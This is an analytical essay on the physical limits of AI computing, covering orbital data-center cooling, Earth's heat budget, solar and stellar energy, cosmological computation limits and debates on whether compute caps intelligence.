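Google and Meta use about 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for cooling, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). If cooling used no power, they could run only about 11 percent more chips. Running the coolant warm can reduce this overhead. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) cites NVIDIA's use of liquid at 45 °C, which can release its heat to the outside air in most climates without refrigeration. Cooling therefore adds only modestly to a building's electricity use, and a company that needs more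 cooling can build on more land. The heat ends up in the surrounding air or water, and the planet can shed only so much of it, a limit that *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR, 2026) discusses.

### Radiators in orbit

A satellite has no air or water around it, so its heat can leave only as infrared light. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

P = 2εσAT⁴,

where A is the panel's area, T its temperature and σ a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect emitter and is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 330 kelvins, or 57 °C, each square meter of panel sheds 1,210 watts. A 1-gigawatt data center would need about 0.83 square kilometers, a square some 900 meters on a side.

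Because heat output rises with the fourth power of temperature, a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller. These figures ignore absorbed sunlight.

| Temperature | Watts per m² of panel | Area for 1 gigawatt, km² |
|---|---|---|
| 250 K (−23 °C) | 400 | 2.5 |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 | 1.2 |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1,210 | 0.83 |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 | 0.65 |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 | 0.38 |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 13,200 | 0.08 |

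The last two rows aren't possible for silicon chips with a simple cooling loop, because the chip has to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow. According to Forethought, modern chips slow themselves down at about 83 to 85 °C, and the liquid normally runs 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip.

A heat pump could raise the radiator's temperature above the chip's, but it needs power. Pumping a gigawatt of heat from 330 to 400 kelvins takes at least 0.21 gigawatts of work, which the radiator also has to shed. The radiator would shrink by 0.36 square kilometers, but the extra power would take another 0.85 square kilometers of solar panels at 250 watts per square meter, a typical figure for arrays in orbit.

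Real radiators also absorb sunlight and infrared radiation from the Earth. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a radiator needs 25 percent more area if it absorbs 20 percent as much heat as it emits, and 67 percent more if it absorbs 40 percent as much. For a 1-megawatt data center, Turyshev arrives at 2,500 square meters, about three times the ideal figure. That estimate counts only one radiating side and includes absorbed heat, a partly blocked view of space and the power the spacecraft uses. Debris also punctures larger radiators more often, so engineers have to divide them into sections that they can shut off separately, which adds valves and mass.

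The solar array is larger still. At 250 watts per square meter, a gigawatt takes 4 square kilometers of panels. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips out behind the solar cells and using the back of each panel as the radiator. At 20 to 30 °C, the back can shed about 370 watts per square meter, which is more than the electricity the panel generates, but the design has to keep heat from the sunlit front away from the chips.

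### Three designs for orbit

In an analysis published in May 2026, Forethought concludes that cooling is unlikely to decide whether orbital data centers succeed. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought estimates that thin carbon-fiber panels with fluid loops could shed 170 to 360, although nobody has flown such panels at the necessary size. On those assumptions, the radiators would make up 2 to 5 percent of total cost.

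Forethought's radiator calculation contains two mistakes. It assumes that white paint, which absorbs only 9 percent of sunlight, absorbs equally little of the infrared from Earth, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. It also counts the heat from Earth on only one side of the panel. Correcting both mistakes lowers the net heat shed at 20 °C from 633 to about 522 watts per square meter. The radiators would then need 21 percent more area, which adds about 1 percent to total cost, so the conclusion still holds. Forethought's further claim that cooling would cost less in orbit than on Earth is weaker, because it assumes that cooling on the ground costs about $3 billion per gigawatt, and sites that use warm liquid without refrigeration should spend less.

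SpaceX presented a satellite design called AI1 in June 2026. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a peak power of 150 kilowatts, a sustained power of 120 kilowatts and a liquid radiator of 110 square meters. The radiator stays edge-on to the Sun, so both faces can emit heat while absorbing little sunlight. To emit the planned 1,400 watts per square meter at an emissivity of 0.9, it would need to be at about 342 kelvins, or 69 °C. At peak power, the radiator would be only about 15 degrees cooler than a chip that is starting to slow down. At sustained power it could run at about 48 °C, which would make cooling the chips much easier.

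AI1's thermal design is therefore physically possible but has little margin at its peak. A gigawatt of sustained power would take about 8,300 of these satellites, with a combined radiator area of 0.92 square kilometers. SpaceX plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027.

On October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite for Project Suncatcher, carrying four of its TPU AI chips and a cooling system of heat pipes and radiators. The chips run for 15 minutes at a time and then shut down to cool, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* puts each run at about 20 minutes and adds that the satellite generates only about 1 kilowatt, enough for one chip at a time. Less than a square meter of radiator at 330 kelvins could shed a kilowatt continuously, so the pauses reflect the design of a small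 satellite. The mission can test how the chips withstand launch and radiation, but not whether a large radiator works.

### Physical and economic obstacles

Physics constrains cooling in orbit because heat leaves only by radiation and silicon fails when it gets too hot. Together these constraints require roughly a square kilometer of radiator per gigawatt, but they don't limit how many gigawatts companies can launch. Distance is another physical constraint, because signals between satellites take time. Present laser links are also far too slow for training large models across many satellites, and Forethought expects early orbital data centers to be useful mainly for running finished models. The slow links are an engineering problem, which Google hopes to reduce by flying satellites close together.

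The main economic obstacle is the price of putting mass into orbit. Turyshev estimates that a satellite needs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing power, while SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1 works out to only about 14. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev finds that a satellite could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch if it is to compete with a data center on the ground. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

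Forethought puts the present launch cost lower, at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, and expects orbital data centers to match the cost of those on Earth once launches fall to about $100 per kilogram. SpaceX would need to reuse each of its Starship rockets about ten times to reach that price. Chip failures add to the expense, because nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit. If 9 percent fail each year, a satellite loses 38 percent of its computing power in five years, and the panels and radiators that served the failed chips sit unused.

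Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said in the fall of 2026 that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. Launch prices alone cannot explain such a large difference. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt and the public Falcon 9 price, launching a gigawatt would cost about $136 billion, less than four times Forethought's estimate for building and running a gigawatt on the ground for five years. The rest would have to come from other costs, such as those of building satellites in small numbers. But even Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, does not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years. Corio thinks the bottlenecks on the ground are permits and grid-connection studies rather than a shortage of power.

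## What changes when a system can acquire hardware and energy

Under P2, the premise that the stock of energy, mass and space is bounded, the cap depends on how much of each an AI system can acquire. Dropping the fixed-hardware premise in stages shows which bound applies at each point. The stages are, in order, better chips on the same power, more chips on Earth, sunlight collected in space, and other stars.

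At full power, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would together need about 30 gigawatts and perform about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second.

### Better chips on the same power

If one AI system controlled all those chips but could never replace them, it could perform at most 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. If it could replace the chips but not draw more power, conventional silicon would allow about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 900 times the original cap. Landauer's limit, at ten erasures per operation, would allow 10³⁰ FLOP/s, or 26 million times the original cap. Reversible chips could exceed that rate on the same power, but the system would need far more of them.

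The fixed-hardware premise doesn't hold for long. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so more than 60 percent of it was less than a year old. A system whose owners buy chips at that rate stays on the same machines for months at most, unless someone prevents the purchases.

### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

The research group Forethought has made the best-known attempt to add up these stages. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chips. A companion note estimates how many orders of magnitude each loop could add to effective compute before it reaches "effective physical limits".

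| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 9 | 32 |

The main text of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses 12 for software, but the summary gives 13, which would make the totals 13, 19, 24 and 33. This difference of one is small compared with the uncertainty in the software figure.

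That figure starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in a lifetime. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, it would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves five orders of magnitude for improvement. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 for learning more efficiently than a brain does, because people spend little of their lives studying, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution found their learning methods by blind search. The total is therefore 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. The calculation doesn't use any law of physics, and the total would fall by one order of magnitude if the model needed only 10²⁸ FLOP.

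The chip figure is Forethought's estimate of the gap to Landauer's limit, assuming ten erasures per operation. The figure would be about 2 without a successor to conventional silicon.

For energy captured on Earth, Forethought multiplies two factors, both of which now look too large. It says AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold and solar power could increase the world's energy supply 3,000-fold. The product is 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

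The first assumes that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and could reach 10 to 30 percent. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.3 terawatts, and demand will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026. AI data centers now have a capacity of perhaps 44 gigawatts and draw 60 to 80 percent of that on average, or roughly 0.8 to 1 percent of the world's electricity. Their share would have to grow 10- to 40-fold to reach 10 to 30 percent. The ceiling is unchanged, but AI has moved closer to it in less than two years.

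*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), part of a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, provides a check on the second factor. It calculates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times today's energy use of 18 terawatts. A 3,000-fold increase would require turning nearly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet into usable energy. If Forethought meant 3,000 times today's electricity, the target would be about 10,000 terawatts, still more than panels on all the land could supply.

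Combining the two checks gives a more direct estimate. If AI received 10 to 30 percent of 6,000 terawatts, it would have 20,000 to 60,000 times its 2025 level of 30 gigawatts. This is an increase of 4.3 to 4.8 orders of magnitude, close to Forethought's estimate of 5 despite considerably different inputs.

Materials might run short first. The solar design in *Part 4* would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium at around 100 terawatts, and of tin at nearly 1,000 terawatts. Covering all land with these panels would take 5.3 billion metric tons of copper, about three and a half times the world's identified resources. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and probably replace the cesium, so these shortages look more like reasons to change the design than fixed limits.

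### How much heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and the source of the energy determines how much of that heat is new to the planet. Sunlight warms bare ground anyway. A solar panel turns some of that light into electricity, which becomes heat a little later and perhaps somewhere else. Fossil fuels, nuclear power and energy beamed down from space all add new heat.

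Solar panels can add heat to the planet because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight it receives. If panels raised that to 71 percent, they would add 3.4 watts per square meter, averaged over the whole surface. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a figure of 1.36 watts per square meter for the current imbalance between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it radiates, which drives global warming. Covering all land with dark panels could therefore warm the climate substantially, even if no fuel were burned.

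The problem is more direct with fuels. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Nachtrieb is at MIT's business school. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper calls collecting solar energy in space "the obvious next step" if AI's growth continues.

A planet sheds heat by the same fourth-power law as a satellite's radiator. By their calculation, an Earth at 100 °C would shed an extra 1.4 × 10⁷ exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), about 22,000 times the 633 exajoules that humanity uses now. If energy use grows exponentially at a rate r, the time it takes to grow by a factor M is

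t = ln M / r.

The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so growing by that factor at 15 percent a year, the growth rate they give for AI, would take 10/0.15, or about 67 years.

The boiling estimate applies a 15 percent growth rate for AI to 633 exajoules, which is the whole world's energy use, including cars, steel mills and heating. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's own consumption at 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that share for all data centers, which used 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 exajoules. Even starting from 1.5 exajoules, which overstates AI's use, AI would need 40 years of 15 percent growth to reach 633 exajoules, so boiling would take about 107 years.

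The paper's simulation has energy demand from AI growing at 15 percent and all other demand at 2 percent. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. Fusion then meets the rising demand until 2200, although by the paper's own formula the heat would have boiled the oceans decades earlier.

Two other corrections bring the date forward. The calculation implies a starting temperature of about −18 °C, which the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of about 15 °C shortens the original 67 years to 62. The 15 percent growth rate is also low for AI. The IEA projects 30 percent annual growth through 2030 for the servers that run it, and at that rate, going from 30 gigawatts to boiling would take 63 years. If AI's power use kept growing 1.9-fold a year, as it did over the past year, it would take 26. The result is a poor forecast because it moves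 from 107 years to 26 when the growth rate changes, but it shows that exponential growth could cause planetary heating on a human timescale.

The Earth would become uninhabitable long before it boiled, as DSHR points out, so boiling is also the wrong threshold. By the same radiation law, warming the Earth 3 °C above today's average temperature takes only about 4 percent more heat than the planet now absorbs. In the 67-year scenario, human energy use would supply that extra heat after 37 years. The warming would actually come sooner, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat.

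Earth's present energy imbalance is about 700 terawatts. Waste heat from all human energy use would reach that level in 24 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. Heat from AI alone, starting from 30 gigawatts, would take 67 years at 15 percent and 16 years at last year's pace. AI's heat is now about 1/23,000 of the imbalance, and Zhu and Zhu agree that it is minor. They also warn of ecological collapse within 6.5 years, but they get that number by dividing the heat needed for another 0.3 °C of warming by the present imbalance, which comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases. Their estimate would be the same without AI, and they offer little evidence that passing 1.5 °C of total warming would by itself cause collapse.

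Heat limits fuel-powered computing on Earth much more tightly than fuel supply does. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to supply 700 terawatts for 700 million years. They write that efficiency cannot get around the heat limit, which is true of power use, but more efficient chips perform more operations for the same heat. At the efficiency ceiling for conventional silicon, 700 terawatts would support about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, about 20 million times the capacity of 2025.

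### The Sun's whole output

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Satellites that collected the rest would receive 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 16 orders of magnitude more than AI's 30 gigawatts. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed surrounding a star with collectors. Engineers usually imagine these as a swarm of separate satellites, because a solid shell would be unstable. Each satellite would radiate its own heat into space, so the Earth's temperature would not limit computing done off the planet.

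Real hardware would fall somewhat short. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square meter receives about 1,360 watts, and present solar arrays in orbit turn about 250 of those into electricity. A complete swarm of such arrays around the Sun at that distance would produce 7 × 10²⁵ watts. At the 70 kilowatts per metric ton that SpaceX gives for its AI1 satellite, the swarm would weigh 10²⁴ kilograms, three times as much as the planet Mercury. Mass would therefore be as serious a constraint as energy, although it hardly matters for the total amount of computing on Earth.

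The mass of the hardware would matter too. At Landauer's limit with ten erasures per operation, the Sun's whole output would support about 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s. Computers with the same speed per kilogram as today's AI racks would need ten times the Sun's mass to reach that rate. The Margolus–Levitin bound allows much more speed per kilogram, but machines that fast have not been invented.

A system can also compute more per joule by operating farther from the Sun. In space a computer can release its heat to surroundings near absolute zero, so cooling it does lower Landauer's limit, but a colder computer needs a larger radiator. A sphere that radiates all of the Sun's output at 300 kelvins needs a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvins, each joule can erase ten times as many bits, but the sphere needs a radius of 170 times the Earth's distance, well beyond Neptune.

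Forethought describes its last stage as capturing all the Sun's energy, but its multipliers reach only about half a percent of the Sun's output. AI's share of electricity in its calculation corresponds to about 6 gigawatts, and increasing that by 300,000 and then by a billion gives 2 × 10²⁴ watts. The total is lower mainly because Forethought leaves most of the energy for other uses and multiplies a figure for Earth that includes only part of the available sunlight. A less cautious calculation would add about two orders of magnitude to Forethought's total of 32.

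### Other stars and the speed of light

Beyond the Sun, an AI system could keep increasing its power supply only by reaching more stars. Suppose it controls every star within a distance X. If stars are spread evenly, its power is proportional to X³, so for power to grow at a rate r, the radius has to grow at r/3. The edge then moves outward at rX/3. Since nothing travels faster than light, exponential growth has to end by the time

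X = 3c/r.

At 15 percent a year, this distance is 20 light-years. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, the stars within it supply about 130 times the Sun's output, and power use reaches that level about 33 years after it reaches the Sun's full output. Their text calls this stage galactic, although the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. If power use grew 1.9-fold a year, the distance would be 4.7 light-years, just past the nearest star.

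After that, expansion can move outward no faster than the speed of light. At that speed, the radius grows in proportion to time and the power supply in proportion to time cubed, so growth continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling. Doubling the power requires a 26 percent increase in radius, which takes about five years when the radius is 20 light-years and 260 years when it is 1,000. These are minimum times, because they assume that ships travel at the speed of light and build collectors around each star instantly.

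Distance also makes it harder to treat computers around different stars as one system. The answer to a question sent 1,000 light-years away arrives 2,000 years later. The total amount of computing could still grow, but an AI system improving itself would mostly have to rely on what its own star could supply.

The accelerating expansion of the universe sets the final limit. Galaxies beyond a certain distance, the horizon, recede faster than light, and more of them cross it as time passes. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine machines that spread outward at nearly the speed of light, convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines can usefully go only halfway to the horizon, because signals from farther out would never arrive. That region holds an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and the expansion of space stretches the returning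 light so much that, on average, only an eighth of its energy survives. Home therefore receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The paper converts this energy into computation by applying Landauer's limit at the lowest temperature such a universe allows. The horizon emits radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and keeping a computer colder than that would take energy. Dividing the available energy by kT ln 2 gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Computers spread out near the matter they use would process only about a sixth as much, because each would lose contact with home after a finite time. A reversible computer might do better in principle, but would have to run almost without errors for an extremely long time.

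Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* reaches a similar number for the past. He applies the Margolus–Levitin bound to all the matter that could have influenced us since the Big Bang, and finds that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. Including information stored in gravity might raise the number of bits to 10¹²⁰, but this figure is provisional without a quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers people had built by the early 2000s is about 10³¹ operations.

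Exponential growth could use up even 10¹²⁰ within centuries. That total is about 2⁴⁰⁰, and 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years, so Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last longer than that. If AI computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would use up the total in roughly 210 years, but the speed of light would slow its growth long before then.

### How quickly AI could reach each cap

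The table shows how long AI's power use would take to grow from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to each level. One column uses last year's growth rate of 1.9-fold, and the other uses the IEA's rate of 30 percent.

| Level | Watts | Orders of magnitude above 30 gigawatts | Years at 1.9-fold a year | Years at 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use | 3.3 × 10¹² | 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
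| All human energy use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2.8 | 10 | 25 |
| Waste heat equal to the Earth's present imbalance | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 | 16 | 38 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 | 19 | 47 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 | 24 | 59 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 16.1 | 58 | 141 |

Only the start of these curves has a precedent. AI's electricity use can nearly double in a year because it is still about 1 percent of the world's total, and power companies can meet the new demand from a much larger system. At that pace, within about seven years AI would need as much electricity as the whole world produced in 2025. After that, it could grow no faster than people or machines could build power plants. The world's electricity use now grows by less than 4 percent a year. At 3.6 percent a year, the electricity supply would take more than 200 years to reach what solar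 panels covering all land could produce.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) examines whether building could become much faster. The title refers to a feedback loop in which automated factories build more automated factories. Forethought expects it to begin with AI systems directing human workers, which might produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so if they made only more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could shorten that to one year. Much later, tiny machines might double in number in days or weeks, since fruit flies and rats can. Forethought calls the analysis rough. Its weakest part is the comparison of factories to fruit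 flies, which don't need to manufacture chips to reproduce.

The *AI Industrial Explosion* series relies on industrial data instead of such analogies. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) uses government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots and AI systems do all the work, that production methods stay the same and that every industry reinvests its output. Such an economy could double in about a year, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share of what it made. But today's economy produces too many services and consumer goods, and too little machinery and metal, to grow that fast right away. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) finds that energy output would first double about four years after full automation, then double again in a little over two years.

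Physics also limits how fast an energy supply can reproduce itself. A solar panel cannot contribute to growth until it has returned the energy used to make it. *Part 4* estimates that a power industry built from present panels would take 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself. It could therefore double no faster than every 13 months, even if it used all its energy to make more panels. AI's power use grew at almost exactly this rate last year. An AI system that had outgrown the rest of the economy and ran on today's solar technology could not sustain AI's present growth rate, because making the panels would leave no electricity for the chips.

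Better panels would raise that limit. Most of the mass of today's panels is there to make them last for decades. *Part 4* describes thin panels designed to last one year. In about ten days, they could generate as much energy as it took to build them, along with their storage and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line. Such a system could double in between ten days and a month, including the factories and supply-chain delays. Nobody has built one, and the design needs a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale.

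Today's electricity supply would have to double about 11 times to match the output of panels on all land. That would take more than 200 years at the present growth of electricity use, about 20 years if robots did all the work with present methods, following the slow start in *Part 2*, and about six months once the thin panels and the factories to make them existed. The cap is 6,000 terawatts in all three cases. The "near" form of P4 therefore depends much more on how fast machines can build other machines than on any constant of physics.

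An AI system needs chips as well as power, and chip production may be harder to scale up than solar panel production. A commenter on *Part 1* argues that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is very complex and its factories take years to build. A reply argues that chipmaking accounts for a small share of the physical capital, so more investment could make up for the delays, and that older types of chip would be easier to produce in quantity. Neither side has modeled the chip industry in detail. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also leaves open whether a shortage of skilled workers is what holds back physical technology. If it isn't, a large supply of AI workers would speed up construction less than these models assume.

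Even on the optimistic view, hardware would lag behind software. Davidson and colleagues estimate the delay in each cycle at about three months for training a new model, many months for producing a new generation of chips in quantity, and years for building a chip factory. They think it about 50 percent likely that software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI did all the research, and about 90 percent likely that software, chip design and chip production together could, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. On their figures, an AI system that could also build hardware would improve more slowly at first than one that kept the same machines, but it would be less likely to stall and would have much more room to improve.

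## Whether a limit on computing is a limit on intelligence

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy and matter can support, but the ceiling argument is about capability. P3 is the claim that a limit on a system's computing also limits how capable it can become. P4 is the claim that this limit on capability is low enough, or near enough, to matter.

### The Landauer case against a singularity

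*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a short post on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, argues directly from Landauer's limit to a cap on intelligence. It assumes first that reversible computers will stay impractical, so that Landauer's limit sets a lasting price on computing of about one euro per 10²² FLOP, and second that general intelligence grows more slowly than computing. The author gives the first assumption a probability of 90 percent and the second about 80 percent, which makes 72 percent for both if they are independent.

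The post gives several reasons for the second assumption. Getting the same result in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because a faster clock raises power steeply and extra processors help only with work that can run in parallel. If 5 percent of a program has to run in sequence, for example, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. Copies of an AI system would similarly interfere with each other, and better algorithms would eventually run out. In the post's example, an AI with an intelligence of 200 points runs on one kilowatt and needs ten times the power to gain a few more points. If "a few" means five, raising the power to a gigawatt would add only 30 points.

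At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 36 million joules, so the price of one euro per 10²² FLOP implies 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. That nearly matches Ho and colleagues' estimate of the ceiling for conventional silicon in 16-bit arithmetic. Landauer's limit, at ten erasures per operation, is more than 100,000 times higher, so the price does not follow from it. A commenter pointed out that the price assumed current technology and put the chance of those assumptions holding below 1 percent.

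Even at this price, large amounts of computing would be affordable. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in a lifetime, which would cost 100 euros. The 10²⁹ FLOP that Forethought assumed for training GPT-6 would cost 10 million euros.

Other commenters objected to the conclusion that growth would stop before a singularity. One agreed that growth would stop at some point, since the universe is finite, but saw no reason for that to happen before AI had far surpassed humans, and thought ten doublings past human level would be plenty. Another pictured progress as an S-shaped curve with humans near the bottom. The author replied that nobody knows where the top is. He noted that evolution brought human IQ into the range of 50 to 200, and said intelligence might level off at 210.

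IQ is a poor scale for this question because it only ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, so 210 has no clear meaning. A commenter said that a machine no smarter than the smartest human would transform the world if it ran 1,000 times faster.

A weaker version of the argument is that AI will surpass people, but its energy needs will prevent a sudden takeoff, meaning a jump from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks. If capability rises only with more computing, a slightly superhuman system has to obtain more chips and power plants before it can become much smarter, and building those takes years.

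This version also depends on software having little room to improve. The scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its training computation describe particular methods, and a better method could get more from the same computation. If software does have little room to improve, the time needed to build hardware would slow AI growth. Landauer's limit would have almost no part in that delay, because present chips are nowhere near it.

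### What a 20-watt brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible at that power. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* used this figure to estimate the cost of training. By the age of 20, a brain has used roughly 3 megawatt-hours. The commenter priced that at $30, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost about $300.

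The post's author objected that a child starts with a genome holding about 700 megabytes of information, which evolution took millions of years to produce. The commenter answered that writing 700 megabytes into a memory would take only about 6 picojoules at 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Evolution may have used many exajoules to find the design, but a physical limit concerns the energy needed to run a mind once someone has the design. The brain is therefore evidence against any claim that thermodynamics rules out low-energy human-level AI, though it doesn't show that engineers know how to build one.

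Stiefel and Coggan get their enormous power requirement for superintelligence by assuming the strictest form of P3, that equal intelligence requires equal computation however the machine works. They write that "No clever codes will produce the same output as a human brain does." They allow that copying the brain's function without its biological detail might reduce the power requirement by a factor of 1,000, but this would still leave present chips billions of times less efficient than a brain.

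Language models allow a rough test of Stiefel and Coggan's efficiency factor of 2.7 × 10¹³. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) divides the brain's 20 watts by a normal speaking rate of 200 words per minute and gets 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips generally used less energy per word. If the factor applied to language, a model would need about 45 gigawatt-hours per word.

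The comparison favors the chips in some ways. While a person talks, the brain also sees, hears and runs the body. The models reach their low figures only by batching, or answering many users at once so that each reading of the weights from memory serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp also finds that brains are far ahead in memory and learning. Human synapses, the connections between neurons, store an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest AI chip in a survey of 170. Training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

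Digital chips and the brain now use similar amounts of energy per operation. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. In 2025 Olin-Ammentorp expected digital chips to match the brain's efficiency over the next decade. Rubin, at 9.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, is already within the brain's range.

### How close the brain is to the limit

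Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* bases a forecast of AI growth on how close the brain is to the physical limits of computation. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could become a million times more efficient after AI reached human level, and an intelligence explosion could pack that progress into a short time. If the brain is close to those limits, reaching human level would use up most of the possible improvement in hardware efficiency, and growth afterward would be slower.

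Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A switch that uses only that much energy fails almost half the time, and one that uses 0.1 eV fails about 1 percent of the time. Cannell therefore estimates that a reliable bit requires about 1 eV. He assumes the same energy for every nanometer of wire that a bit travels, which comes to about 1 watt for all the wiring in a brain, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals.

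Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell treats a strong synapse as an analog device that multiplies with 8-bit precision. Analog devices represent a number by a quantity of charge, and random variation makes the number imprecise unless the charge is large, so he estimates that one multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers. The total for the brain is 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within roughly one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He puts GPUs, the type of chip most AI runs on, within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limit.

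*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only 0.02 eV has to become heat, which lowers the minimum by a factor of 50. Multiplication can also be digital. Cannell's analog method requires about 6,000 eV for an 8-bit multiplication, while a digital device that erased its 16 input bits at Landauer's limit would need less than 0.32 eV. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

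Cannell answered that he meant conventional irreversible computers, which do turn all of each bit's energy into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He also complained that the critic had not analyzed a real multiplier. The standard circuit overwrites 176 output bits per multiplication, which would take about 3 eV at Landauer's limit and 176 eV at Cannell's figure of 1 eV per reliable bit, before counting any wires. Both totals are well below 6,000 eV. The Landauer total is the minimum physics requires, and Cannell's is more than 50 times higher because it reflects what familiar engineering can do.

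Measurements of nerve cells suggest a much larger gap. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to process one bit of visual information, or some 17 million times Landauer's limit. The physicist David Wolpert also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along its fiber (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

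The newest estimate supports the opposite conclusion. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated networks of up to 15,600 neurons and scaled the results up to a whole brain. They conclude that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that its power for computing and communication is only 1.26 times Landauer's limit.

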